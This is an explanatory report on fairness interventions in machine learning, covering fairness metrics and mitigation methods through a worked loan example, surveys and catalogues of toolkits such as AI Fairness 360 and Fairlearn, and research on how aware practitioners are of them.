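# Why practitioners struggle to find and choose fairness interventions

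## What is a fairness intervention, and what choices does it demand?

A fairness intervention is any method, software or procedure for detecting or reducing unfair bias in a machine learning system. These systems use patterns in records of past cases to predict outcomes in new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay or a job applicant will suit the post. If past decisions were unequal, the records reflect that inequality and the model learns it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau whose files show companies systematically favouring white men for senior board functions. A model that learns from those files will keep recommending white men for these posts.

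An obvious fairness intervention, deleting the column that records sex or race, often does little because other columns give the same information away (postcode, for instance, often tracks race). Kamiran and Calders tested it using a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict from US census data who earns more than $50,000 a year. With the sex column included, the share of men predicted to have a high income was 16.48 percentage points higher than the share of women. Without the column, the gap was 16.65 points. On Dutch census data, deleting the column helped more, but a gap of almost 18 points remained.

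Researchers have therefore built more elaborate remedies, hundreds of them in the past 15 years according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025). Practitioners, the people who build, test or manage machine learning systems at work, have made limited use of these remedies, and many don't know the software exists, according to *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025). Part of the reason may be how much a practitioner has to decide before the software is useful.

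### Metrics, methods and toolkits

Writers on fairness use "intervention" loosely. Mim and colleagues apply it to standalone tools, packages, libraries and frameworks, and also to Deon, an ethics checklist that computes nothing. Separating metrics, mitigation methods and toolkits clears up much of the confusion.

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a model treats groups or individuals. A bank can compute one every month without changing whom it refuses. A bias mitigation method is an algorithm that changes a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a measured unfairness. A fairness toolkit is a software package that gives developers a set of metrics and often mitigation methods. One of the best known is IBM's AI Fairness 360, or AIF360. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation methods. Another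 is Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and is now a community project. AIF360 can therefore count as one intervention or as dozens, depending on whether one counts the package or the tools in it, and a developer who "uses a fairness toolkit" may have only computed a single metric.

Most metrics compare groups, so someone has to choose the groups. They are defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race, and the right attribute depends on the application. Which group counts as privileged, meaning historically at an advantage, also depends on the application. In the experiments of Bellamy and colleagues, the privileged group is older people in a German credit dataset and women in a dataset on criminal reoffending. Some metrics instead check whether similar individuals receive similar outcomes, which requires a way to measure similarity.

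### A loan model under three metrics

For example, a bank's applicants might fall into two groups, A and B, with A the privileged one. Three common metrics compare how the two groups fare. In the formulas, P(approved | B) is the probability that an applicant from B is approved.

- Demographic parity difference = P(approved | B) − P(approved | A)
- Disparate impact ratio = P(approved | B) ÷ P(approved | A)
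- Equal opportunity difference = P(approved | B, would repay) − P(approved | A, would repay)

The demographic parity difference and the disparate impact ratio both compare two approval rates and ignore who would have repaid. The equal opportunity difference covers only the people who would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), reasoning that people who pay back their loans should have an equal chance of getting one. Equal treatment gives 0 for the two differences and 1 for the ratio.

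The numbers in this example are invented. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants; 70 in A and 50 in B would repay. The bank's model approves 60 people from A, of whom 56 would repay, and 30 from B, of whom 25 would repay. The bank then adjusts the model to approve 50 people from B, of whom 40 would repay, and leaves the approvals for A unchanged.

| | Before: 30 approved in B | After: 50 approved in B |
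| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate in A | 60/100 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Approval rate in B | 30/100 = 0.30 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Demographic parity difference | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Share of A's repayers approved | 56/70 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of B's repayers approved | 25/50 = 0.50 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.30 | 0 |

Before the adjustment, all three metrics show a large disadvantage for B. Afterwards, they give different results, even though the arithmetic is correct. A team that chose equal opportunity can report the problem solved, while a team that chose demographic parity still has a ten-point gap to explain.

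Many developers would treat the ratio of 0.83 as a pass because it is above 0.80, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators apply to hiring. But meeting that threshold does not show that a loan model is fair. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a page of the toolkit's user guide, warns that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law, and that even there it only helps to establish a preliminary case of discrimination.

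Other metrics give still different results. After the adjustment, the bank approves 4 of the 30 people in A who would default, or 0.13, and 10 of the 50 in B, or 0.20. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires approval rates to match among defaulters as well as repayers, so the adjusted model still fails it. AIF360 also has an "average odds difference", which averages the gaps among defaulters and repayers. Here it is +0.03, and in the toolkit's sign convention a positive value means an advantage for B. The same fifty approvals therefore count as bias against B, no bias, or a slight bias in B's favour, depending on the metric.

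Hardt and colleagues argue that demographic parity is seriously flawed. A perfect model would violate it, because approving all 120 repayers and nobody else means approving 70 people in A and 50 in B, a demographic parity difference of −0.20. The bank could also reach perfect parity by keeping its careful choices in A and approving 60 people from B at random, about half of whom would default. Both objections assume that the record of who repays is trustworthy. Fairlearn recommends considering demographic parity when it isn't, either because the data misrepresent the world or because they accurately record an unjust situation. The labels on which equal opportunity depends may then hold little value. Bellamy and colleagues add that researchers have proved it impossible to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Practitioners therefore have to choose, and the choice depends on a judgement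 about the data and about justice that no toolkit can compute.

### Three places to intervene

After choosing a metric, the bank still has to choose how to improve it. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes the trained model's outputs. Access often determines the choice. Bellamy and colleagues explain that a team that can change neither the training data nor the learning algorithm, perhaps because it bought the model from a vendor, can only use post-processing.

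**Reweighing** is a pre-processing method from Kamiran and Calders. It leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more in training. Each combination of group and label gets the weight

W = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

which is the share of records one would expect in that combination if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share actually there. Suppose the bank trains on the 200 applicants above, knowing who repaid. Half belong to A and 60% repay, so one would expect 30% of the records to be repayers from A. The actual figure is 35%, and the weight is 0.30 ÷ 0.35 = 0.857. The same sum gives 1.333 for defaulters from A, 1.2 for repayers from B and 0.8 for defaulters from B. With these weights each group looks like 60 repayers and 40 defaulters, and a model that learns from the weighted data has less reason to link group B with default.

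Pre-processing can reduce a model's unfairness, but it doesn't guarantee a fair model. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) reports that models can remain substantially unfair afterwards. Reweighing also needs a learning algorithm that accepts weights. For algorithms that don't, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others. They also describe a blunter method, "massaging", which changes the labels themselves. On the bank's data, it would relabel ten defaulters from B as repayers and ten repayers from A as defaulters, picking the borderline cases. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) lists more than ten papers on relabelling alone, so a team that has settled on pre-processing still has many methods to choose from.

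**A training constraint** works on the learning instead. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Agarwal and colleagues look for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep a fairness gap within a set limit. For demographic parity the problem reads

minimise P(wrong prediction), subject to |P(approved | group) − P(approved)| ≤ ε for every group

where ε is the violation the bank will tolerate. The unadjusted model approves 90 of 200 people, or 0.45, which puts A 0.15 above the average and B 0.15 below it. With ε at 0.05 that model is out of bounds. The adjusted one approves 110 people, or 0.55, and with A at 0.60 and B at 0.50 it just qualifies.

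To find such a model, the algorithm trains in rounds. After each one, it raises the penalty on any constraints that the current model violates. For the bank, this means the next round penalizes refusing someone from B and approving someone from A more heavily. The result is a mixture of the models from all the rounds, and the system picks one at random for each applicant. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers, which a bank might find hard to defend to customers.

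In return, the bank does not need to know an applicant's group when it makes the decision, and it can keep its usual learning algorithm if that algorithm accepts weights. Equal opportunity and equalized odds fit the same mathematical form, but calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group, does not. A team that cares most about calibration therefore needs a different method. The original version handles only yes-or-no decisions, but *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two classes.

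**Group-specific thresholds** are the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. Many models produce a score, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 60 out of 100, and 30 people in B score above it. If the bank lowers the cut-off to 52 for B alone, another 20 might be approved, 15 of whom would repay. That would turn the "before" column of the table into the "after" column without retraining the model. Equal opportunity needs only one fixed cut-off per group, but equalized odds may also require randomising some decisions, because a single pair of cut-offs seldom equalises approval rates among both repayers and defaulters.

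The drawback is that the bank must know each applicant's group at the moment of decision and must treat equal scores differently. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this information may not be available. Kamiran and Calders reject its use on principle, calling it contradictory to consult the protected attribute in order to make decisions independent of it. They also note that doing so is awkward for anyone legally accountable for the result.

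These methods also target different definitions of fairness. Reweighing pushes towards demographic parity, the thresholds above achieve equal opportunity, and the training constraint enforces whichever definition the team writes into it. A bank that measures success by equal opportunity but uses reweighing has chosen a method that does not match its metric, and the software may not prevent this.

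### From awareness to maintenance

In a real project, the method also has to suit the type of data, the prediction task and the kind of model already in use, as Defrance and colleagues point out. A solution from one setting may be wrong for another, a problem the field calls the "portability trap". It is also hard to predict how well a method will perform on new data. To get an intervention working, a practitioner has to go through roughly five steps: knowing that interventions exist, searching for them, comparing the candidates, integrating one into the system and maintaining it.

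Search cost is the time and effort spent discovering which interventions exist. People who have never heard of fairness interventions do not search for them, so awareness counts as a separate step. Inconsistent vocabulary makes searching harder. The Fairlearn guide lists "independence", "group fairness", "statistical parity" and "disparate impact" as other names for demographic parity, but in AIF360 "disparate impact" refers only to the ratio.

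Selection cost is the time and effort spent understanding, comparing and trying interventions before settling on one. Mim and colleagues group searching and selection together when they describe difficulty in "searching for and deciding among available interventions" as a challenge to adoption. The two are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, a large toolkit reduces searching by putting dozens of metrics in one place, but its user still has to choose among them.

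Small inconsistencies also make selection harder. For the unadjusted loan model, AIF360 would report a demographic parity difference of −0.30. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest approval rate from the highest, so it would report 0.30 without indicating which group is worse off. The formula of Kamiran and Calders also gives 0.30, but it is signed, so a negative value would indicate an advantage for B. Documentation does not always help either, since Defrance and colleagues could not find a statement in AIF360's online documentation of which notion of fairness reweighing is meant to achieve.

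Before AIF360 was released, early mock-ups of its web demonstration had users pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics. This overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, Bellamy and colleagues write, "since it required choices they were not yet equipped to make". The team reduced the opening choice to one of three datasets and showed the results for all five metrics at once. This is a designer's anecdote, not a measurement, but the mock-ups offered at most five metrics, while the toolkit has more than 71.

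After choosing an intervention, practitioners still have to integrate it into their software and maintain it as the data and the model change. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), eleven practitioners thought aloud while trying AIF360 and Fairlearn. Among other things, they needed to learn a toolkit quickly, because workplaces allow little time for it, and to fit it into an existing software pipeline. *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (Cannavale, Voria and colleagues) examined 20 open-source projects and found that developers typically added code for measuring fairness early and then hardly changed it. Code for mitigating bias was rare, was added late and did not last long.

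## How many interventions are available, and how do they differ?

The best available counts are 341 research papers on bias mitigation methods and 62 open-source software projects. A paper describes an algorithm that a practitioner may have to program from scratch, while a software project is ready to install but may contain fifteen algorithms or none.

### Published methods

The figure of 341 comes from the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*. The survey started with 100 papers covered by four earlier surveys. Searching six research databases, most recently in July 2022, and following up references brought the total to 309. Researchers were then asked to check the descriptions of their papers, and their replies led to another 32. A thorough search had therefore missed almost a tenth of the final total, and a practitioner with only an afternoon to search would presumably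 miss far more.

Most of the papers (212) describe interventions during training. Another 123 describe changes to the data and 56 describe changes to the outputs, known as post-processing. Some papers are counted in more than one group. A team that can use only post-processing has the fewest papers to choose from. The number of papers found also grew quickly, from fewer than ten a year up to 2016 to 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018.

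The count of 341 understates how many interventions exist today. The survey covers only classification, where a model assigns each case to a category, and only tabular data, meaning rows and columns like a bank's loan records. It leaves out methods that work solely on images or text, and everything after July 2022. But the count probably overstates how many distinct options a practitioner has, because the papers fall into 13 families that each share a basic approach. Many methods may also be hard to obtain as software. Only ten of the 15 most cited works had public implementations in the fairness toolkits the survey considered.

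Later reviews have not replaced this count. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still cites the count's breakdown by stage. *Whose fairness?* (2026) gathered 692 papers, but any paper that explicitly focused on AI bias could qualify, whether or not it proposed a remedy.

### Software on GitHub

Mim and colleagues compiled their catalogue of 62 interventions from GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, and published it in July 2025. They took ten tools from earlier work, noted the terms that described them on GitHub, and searched for terms such as "AI fairness" and "bias mitigation", collecting the top ten results for each. Two authors then independently classified every project using its documentation, code and any related research paper, and settled their disagreements together.

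Relevant projects usually appeared in the top five or six results, so a limit of ten was reasonable. The limit could still exclude a project with an unusual description, and the search could not find software hosted elsewhere.

| Feature | Projects, out of 62 |
| --- | --- |
| Active (someone changed the code within the past year) | 20 |
| Only detects bias | 30 |
| Also mitigates bias | 32 |
| Supports classification | 52 |
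| Supports regression (predicting a number, such as income) | 34 |
| Supports language models or other language processing | 10 |

Nearly half of the projects measure bias but don't mitigate it. A bank could use one to find that its loan model disadvantages one group, but would need a second piece of software to change the model. An auditor might need only the measurement. The split between projects that only measure bias and those that also mitigate it isn't quite exact, because at least one of the 32 mitigates bias without measuring it.

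Only 32% of the projects were active. An abandoned project may still compute a metric correctly, but its users have to fix it themselves when the software it depends on changes.

Many projects support more than one prediction task, so the last three rows of the table overlap. The figure for language models is probably the most out of date. For example, according to Oracle's *Release Notes* (2025), in March 2025 the company added a way to measure whether a language model is more toxic about some groups of people than others to its Guardian AI package.

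The catalogue includes software for Python, R, Julia, Scala and Svelte, but the active projects support only Python and R. Most active projects have an MIT or Apache licence, which lets a company build the code into its own product without publishing that product's code. Some other projects use the GPL or AGPL, which require derivative works to remain open source, so a company that sells software might have to rule them out.

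The labels developers give their projects are less informative. Mim and colleagues distinguish between tools, toolkits, packages, libraries and frameworks. By their definitions, a framework controls the flow of a program, whereas a package leaves that control to the developer. The technical difference is real, but developers don't use the words consistently. LinkedIn calls its LiFT software a library on GitHub, although the name is short for LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit. Someone who searched only for "toolkits" could miss good candidates.

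Most projects are also general-purpose. Among those that run calculations, 82% specify no application area. The specialised projects cover areas such as healthcare, energy management and online news recommendation. Some projects run no calculations and only offer guidance, such as an ethics checklist. They make up 25% of the active projects and 11% of the inactive ones.

Other searches give different totals. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, found 23 libraries through research papers and two lists curated by university researchers. They kept 13, partly because they wanted only open-source Python packages. They also dropped two libraries that shared names with unrelated software, and another that had since become Fairlearn. Seven of the 13 both detect and mitigate bias, and the other six only detect it, which is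 close to the even split in the larger catalogue.

The 13 libraries differ widely in popularity. GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it or show approval. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn had about 65% of all the stars in Das and colleagues' sample, while Transparent AI had six stars. Stars measure interest rather than use, but they suggest that most of the libraries get little attention.

New projects also keep appearing. In April 2026, *FairLogue* (2026) introduced a toolkit for clinical models that examines combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together, and a package called scikit-fair appeared on PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software. *Bita* (2025) lists more programs for fairness testing, some for narrow tasks such as image classification or sentiment analysis. Cloud companies sell fairness services too, including Amazon's SageMaker Clarify. Any count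 will therefore go out of date, and some of the tools counted build on others. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, for example, builds on Fairlearn.

### How long projects last

Two members of the same team had worked on an earlier study of how fairness projects survive, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, May 2025). In that study, 43% of the projects came from industry, 40% from universities and 17% from individuals. Industry projects generally had the most community activity. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, for instance, had 637 code changes accepted in 2022. But some university and individual projects also lasted for years, so a project can survive without a large company's backing.

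The paper's abstract reports that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within their first three years, but the body doesn't show how the team calculated this figure. The sample size is also unclear. The abstract gives 50 projects, the introduction and conclusion give 61, and the findings give 62. The paper classifies 32.2% of projects as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived (made read-only by their owners). Those percentages fit a sample of 59.

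The paper also doesn't explain how the team handled projects that were too new to assess. Nobody could know in 2024 whether a project that began in 2023 would last three years, and counting it as one that did would make the failure rate look too low. The team also didn't compare fairness projects with other open-source software, so the 53% figure isn't enough to conclude that fairness projects become inactive unusually early. It is safer to say that about two-thirds of the projects were inactive or archived when the team examined them.

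The catalogue published in July also found 32% of projects active, but this is not independent confirmation because the studies share authors and largely the same data. They also define "active" differently. The catalogue counted a project as active if it had a commit (a recorded change to its code) within the past year. Mim, Vares and colleagues looked for a commit within the past six months and also used a statistical model, trained on 1,003 other repositories, to classify each project. The shorter window should normally catch fewer projects, but the share was the same, perhaps because few projects had their last commit between six and twelve months earlier. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) again reports 20 active projects out of 62, but counts activity such as resolved issues as well as commits.

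The survival study also compared active and inactive projects, and found that active ones had significantly more contributors, commits and accepted changes. This is less informative than it seems, because the team compared the projects on the same 12 measures that its model had used to classify them. The two groups were therefore likely to differ on those measures anyway.

### AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn in 2026

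Most user studies of fairness toolkits concern AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. Both are free and popular, but they have developed differently since their early releases.

| | AI Fairness 360 | Fairlearn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metrics | More than 70 ready-made | Common group metrics, and a tool that applies other metrics to each group |
| Mitigation methods | About 15 | 7 |
| Data | Best suited to tables | Mainly tables; its developers have not explored images or text |
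| Languages | Python 3.8 to 3.11, and R | Python 3.11 or later |
| Latest release, as of June 2026 | April 2024 | June 2026 |
| Licence | Apache | MIT |

The gap in the number of metrics matters less than it seems. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* explains that its MetricFrame tool works with any metric for supervised learning, which is learning from examples with known answers. A bank could calculate a measure it already uses, such as accuracy, separately for each group. AI Fairness 360 has more ready-made options. Its *Getting Started* describes metrics that compare similar individuals and others that measure how unequally a model's benefits are spread across everyone. The toolkit also has "detectors", which search for the subgroups that a model treats worst. These would help a team that doesn't know in advance which groups to compare.

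Mitigation methods are hard to count, even within one toolkit. AI Fairness 360 started with nine, and its GitHub page now lists 15. The *Algorithms* page of its technical documentation also lists 15, but only 13 entries appear on both lists. One of the unmatched entries is a wrapper that lets the toolkit use models from another library, so it isn't itself a mitigation method.

Fairlearn's *Mitigations* lists six methods, and the release notes for version 0.13.0 record a seventh. Six of the seven come from research papers that AI Fairness 360 also draws on, so both toolkits offer the training constraint of Agarwal and colleagues and a post-processing method based on the work of Hardt and colleagues. Fairlearn lacks some methods that AI Fairness 360 offers, including reweighing and a post-processing method for calibrated scores. The latter could matter to a lender that prioritizes calibration.

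Both toolkits work best with models trained on data like a bank's customer records. They largely follow the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. Fairlearn's methods work with any model that has, or can be given, scikit-learn's standard commands for training and prediction. Several of its methods handle only yes-or-no decisions, but two can also limit the average error in each group when there are more than two possible answers. Either toolkit can compute metrics from the outputs of image and text models, but a team working with language models would do better to start with the ten specialised candidates in the catalogue.

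AI Fairness 360 also has two interfaces, an older one and a newer one that is compatible with scikit-learn. According to its documentation, they can give slightly different results. Even in the newer interface, reweighing breaks scikit-learn's conventions, so it can be hard to include in a pipeline, the chain of steps that turns raw data into predictions. Such incompatibility affects a practitioner more than the number of methods does, because working around it may take days.

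Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 now differ most clearly in maintenance. piwheels' *fairlearn*, a release history on an archive of Python packages, shows new versions in December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026. AI Fairness 360 has had no release since April 2024, but its code has been updated since then. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360*, a page in a directory of open-source projects, lists an update in November 2025 and 210 open issues. A project last changed in November 2025 would count as active in July 2026 under the one-year rule but not under the six-month rule.

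Slow maintenance makes AI Fairness 360 harder to use alongside other software. It officially supports Python only up to version 3.11, while Fairlearn supports only 3.11 and later, so a team that wants to compare them in one environment has to use 3.11. AI Fairness 360 also needs specific versions of many other packages, which can conflict with a team's existing software, so its developers strongly recommend installing it in a separate environment. However, only AI Fairness 360 is available for R, which may matter most to a team that works in that language.

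### Which differences should decide the choice

A practitioner can quickly check most of the differences that can rule a project out: whether it mitigates bias or only measures it, which prediction tasks and programming languages it supports, what its licence allows, and when it was last updated. The stage of intervention matters just as much to a team that can't retrain its model. Whether the developers call their software a toolkit or a library matters very little. The number of metrics a project offers is also a poor guide, since a team may need only two or three.

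These checks shorten the list. Suppose a bank wants to reduce bias in its loan model and will accept only maintained software. Mim, Zohra and colleagues found that half of the 20 active projects offer mitigation, which leaves about ten of the original 62. Most of those probably support classification, because most of the catalogue does. If the bank bought its model from a vendor, it may have even fewer options, because post-processing is more common among the inactive projects.

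The bank could examine ten projects in a week or so, but it would then have to choose among the methods and metrics in the one it picked. AI Fairness 360, for example, has about 15 methods and more than 70 metrics, which make over 1,000 possible pairs. Many of those pairs make no sense for a loan model, but the bank has to learn enough about them to know which. The toolkit's developers acknowledge on GitHub that working out which metrics and algorithms suit a given case "may be confusing".

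## Do practitioners know that these interventions exist?

Around 2020, many practitioners had probably never heard of a fairness toolkit. This is probably less common now, but nobody can say by how much, because researchers have mostly asked small groups of volunteers.

There are also four separate things to know: that bias matters, that tools for dealing with it exist, which tools exist, and what they do. A data scientist at the bank might worry about unfair refusals without knowing that software exists to check for them. Another might have heard of fairness toolkits but be unable to name one. Someone who can name AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn may still not know how equal opportunity differs from demographic parity. Researchers often use "awareness" for several of these, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are.

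### Where the claim comes from

In their abstract, Mim and colleagues write that "many practitioners" are unaware that interventions exist. In their discussion, they write that "most practitioners" may not know of "the various interventions available to them". The second description is easier to meet. It could include a data scientist who uses Fairlearn every week, and so knows that interventions exist, but has never heard of the other 61 projects in the catalogue.

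Mim and colleagues tested neither version. They studied code repositories and documentation, and mention interviews with practitioners only as a future plan. They cite a 2021 paper by Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh both for the claim about "most practitioners" and for the claim that practitioners may lack the expertise to use interventions well.

Lee and Singh used an exploratory focus group, interviews and an anonymous survey to compare six open-source toolkits with practitioners' needs. They wanted to find gaps between the toolkits and those needs, not to estimate how many practitioners had heard of the toolkits. According to Thirunahari's student slides, which share the paper's title, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, the interviewees already had experience of fairness problems. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn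 and colleagues (2026) list the paper among early studies in which many participants had never used, or even heard of, such tools. The paper is therefore reasonable evidence that unfamiliarity was common among the people Lee and Singh reached. It is now five years old, and it doesn't establish what share of practitioners in general are unfamiliar with these tools.

### Recognising bias as a problem

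Practitioners have no reason to look for a fairness tool until they know that bias matters. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reports what it describes as the first systematic study of fairness work in commercial machine learning teams. The study interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners from a wider range of workplaces.

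The first six interviews were with product managers. The researchers asked whether their teams regularly discussed fairness and whether they had ever run into fairness problems, and defined the word only if someone asked. Some managers could think of no examples at first, but realised after a few more questions that they did have some. In the other 29 interviews, the researchers went through each stage of development and asked people to recall times when their team had discovered a fairness problem. They also asked what each person would have wanted to know from an all-knowing oracle then.

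The survey suggests that most of this group already recognized the problem. Of the about 168 respondents who were asked whether their team had found potential fairness issues in its products, 49% said yes. Of those who said no, 80% suspected they might have missed some, so about nine in ten respondents had either found or suspected an issue.

Holstein and colleagues don't report how many people had heard of fairness toolkits, and such a figure would have meant little at the time, because they describe integrated toolkits as still being developed. Without these toolkits, teams tried other approaches. Of the about 56 respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had tried collecting more training data, which was the most common approach. Several interviewees said that their teams had searched the research literature for fairness metrics, so they knew that metrics existed,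 but they often found none that suited their application. Another interviewee, a technical manager in educational software, wanted a fairness checklist like the ones developers use for accuracy. The manager believed that nothing of the kind existed, "or at least it hasn't been disseminated", and a practitioner inside a company can't easily tell which of the two is true.

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) found much more confusion in a more recent study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, for which they interviewed 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries. Their invitations asked for experience with AI projects and did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. They asked each person what fairness meant in software or AI development, and then for an example from their own work.

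Most participants began by confusing fairness with accuracy or robustness. One, an R&D specialist in computer vision, said it was the "first time I hear about fairness". Another said a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Most people gave fuller answers by the end of the interviews, but by then the interviewers had given a definition and examples to anyone unfamiliar with the idea. The later answers therefore show what people could grasp in 45 minutes rather than what they knew beforehand.

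Even the fuller answers often had little to do with what fairness toolkits measure. Twelve of the 26 defined fairness as having balanced, accurate and unbiased data. Ten defined it by how the model behaves, for example whether sex or race influences its decisions, and four defined it as ethical conduct during development. When asked for an example, 13 described a problem with the quality or balance of their data, and only four described the effect of a sensitive attribute. Someone who thinks of fairness as balanced data may never look for software that compares approval rates between groups.

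The difference between the two studies is probably due more to recruitment than to time. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias. Judging whether awareness has changed requires many more studies, which the 2026 review provides.

### The 2026 review of industry studies

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", a field that includes explainability, privacy and safety as well as fairness. (Deng also led the 2022 think-aloud study of AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn.) They started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases. They then searched databases covering other disciplines, checking the first 300 results for each query. Finally, they followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new.

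They kept only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people working on AI in industry, which excluded papers that only proposed or tested an algorithm. The search ran up to August 2025, and the earliest papers it found are from 2019. Two team members took notes on the papers' methods, results and recommendations, and the whole team helped group these notes into themes. They did all the reading and analysis without generative AI.

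Far more of the papers date from 2023 (37) and 2024 (49) than from 2019 (two) and 2020 (11). Interviews are the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants per paper. Surveys appear in 28 papers, and only two papers report controlled experiments.

Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists, matters and is relevant to one's organisation. They distinguish this from knowledge, which they define as the skills needed to act on it. By this definition, awareness has grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until a researcher asked about them, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, participants could more often explain why responsible AI matters, even if it was not part of their job.

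The best evidence of a real change is a study by Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Because the participants were the same, different recruitment can't explain the result, although the first interview may have made them more alert to ethics. In Marie Oldfield's 2024 survey, a larger share of respondents also considered fairness important than in Holstein and colleagues' 2019 survey. That comparison is weaker evidence because the two surveys differed in design and respondents.

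These findings mostly concern whether people know that bias matters. A developer who has attended a company presentation on responsible AI can count as aware without having heard of any fairness toolkit.

### Knowing that toolkits exist, and which ones

*Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly measuring practitioners' familiarity with particular toolkits. It surveyed 117 professionals about how clear and useful they found different definitions of fairness, how much fairness mattered compared with qualities such as accuracy and security, and which people and tools a team needs at each stage of development. Respondents generally considered fairness less important than accuracy or security.

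In one question, respondents could say at which stages of development each of five tools would be useful, or answer "No idea". At least 39% answered "No idea" for AI Fairness 360, and the same share did for the Responsible AI Toolkit from the consultancy PwC. The share was at least 26% for Fairlearn, at least 24% for Google's TensorFlow Fairness Indicators, and at least 22% for Google's What-If Tool, which lets users explore how a model's predictions change.

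These figures are only a rough guide to who had heard of the tools. Some people who answered "No idea" may have known the name but not where the tool fits into development. Others may have guessed, since a name like "Fairness Indicators" makes that easy. Even so, AI Fairness 360 did strikingly badly for one of the two toolkits that researchers have studied most.

The shares answering "No idea" would probably have been higher in a sample of ordinary practitioners. The researchers recruited through an online platform and looked for people in technical jobs who were highly motivated at work. They also removed 32 people who said they had never worked on a machine learning project in which fairness was critical, and who were presumably among the least likely to know about fairness toolkits.

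Deng and colleagues report that familiarity with toolkits was low before 2022 and that use has grown since 2023. Researchers in the earlier studies often had to introduce participants to the tools. By the later studies, many participants already used toolkits at work, for example to audit their companies' products, and some had adapted them to their own workflows. Participants also praised the toolkits because they didn't have to program everything from scratch.

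The growth is plausible, but the studies behind it are hard to compare directly. Deng and colleagues cite five studies for low familiarity with toolkits, and none would be expected to include many experienced users. Two are by Lee and Singh, and a third is the 2022 think-aloud study, which recruited people because they had never used a fairness toolkit. The other two concern machine learning outside the big technology companies and the use of AI in remote psychiatry in India.

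The five studies cited for the growth in awareness since 2023 lean towards specialists instead. One is about the new business of auditing AI systems for ethical problems, and another includes practitioners who specialise in fairness. Auditors and fairness specialists are much more likely than the average developer to know the toolkits, so part of the apparent growth may come from a change in whom researchers interviewed.

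The growth can still be real. Deng and colleagues also found that companies had created dedicated responsible AI jobs in these years, and the people who hold those jobs are practitioners too. But a company can hire two specialists who use Fairlearn every day while its other 200 developers remain as unfamiliar with it as before. The review gives good reason to think that more people use fairness toolkits than in 2021, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a typical machine learning engineer could name one.

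### Knowing what the tools do

Practitioners' awareness of fairness metrics and methods has grown faster than their knowledge of what these do. According to Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report that even practitioners with responsible AI duties often lack the expertise or training those duties require. That count covers every topic in the review, from privacy to explainability, but Deng and colleagues consider the problem especially clear in fairness testing.

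Interview studies from 2021, 2022 and 2025 found similar gaps in knowledge. Practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity, or between in-processing and post-processing. At the bank, such a person could not tell why two metrics gave conflicting results for the adjusted loan model, or which result mattered.

Some practitioners respond by running every metric in a toolkit. Agathe Balayn, who co-wrote the review, and three colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners did this without understanding the metrics, and then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. With so many metrics, some will probably look good for almost any model. Telling these practitioners about more toolkits would not help them, and might make their arguments more convincing to colleagues who know even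 less.

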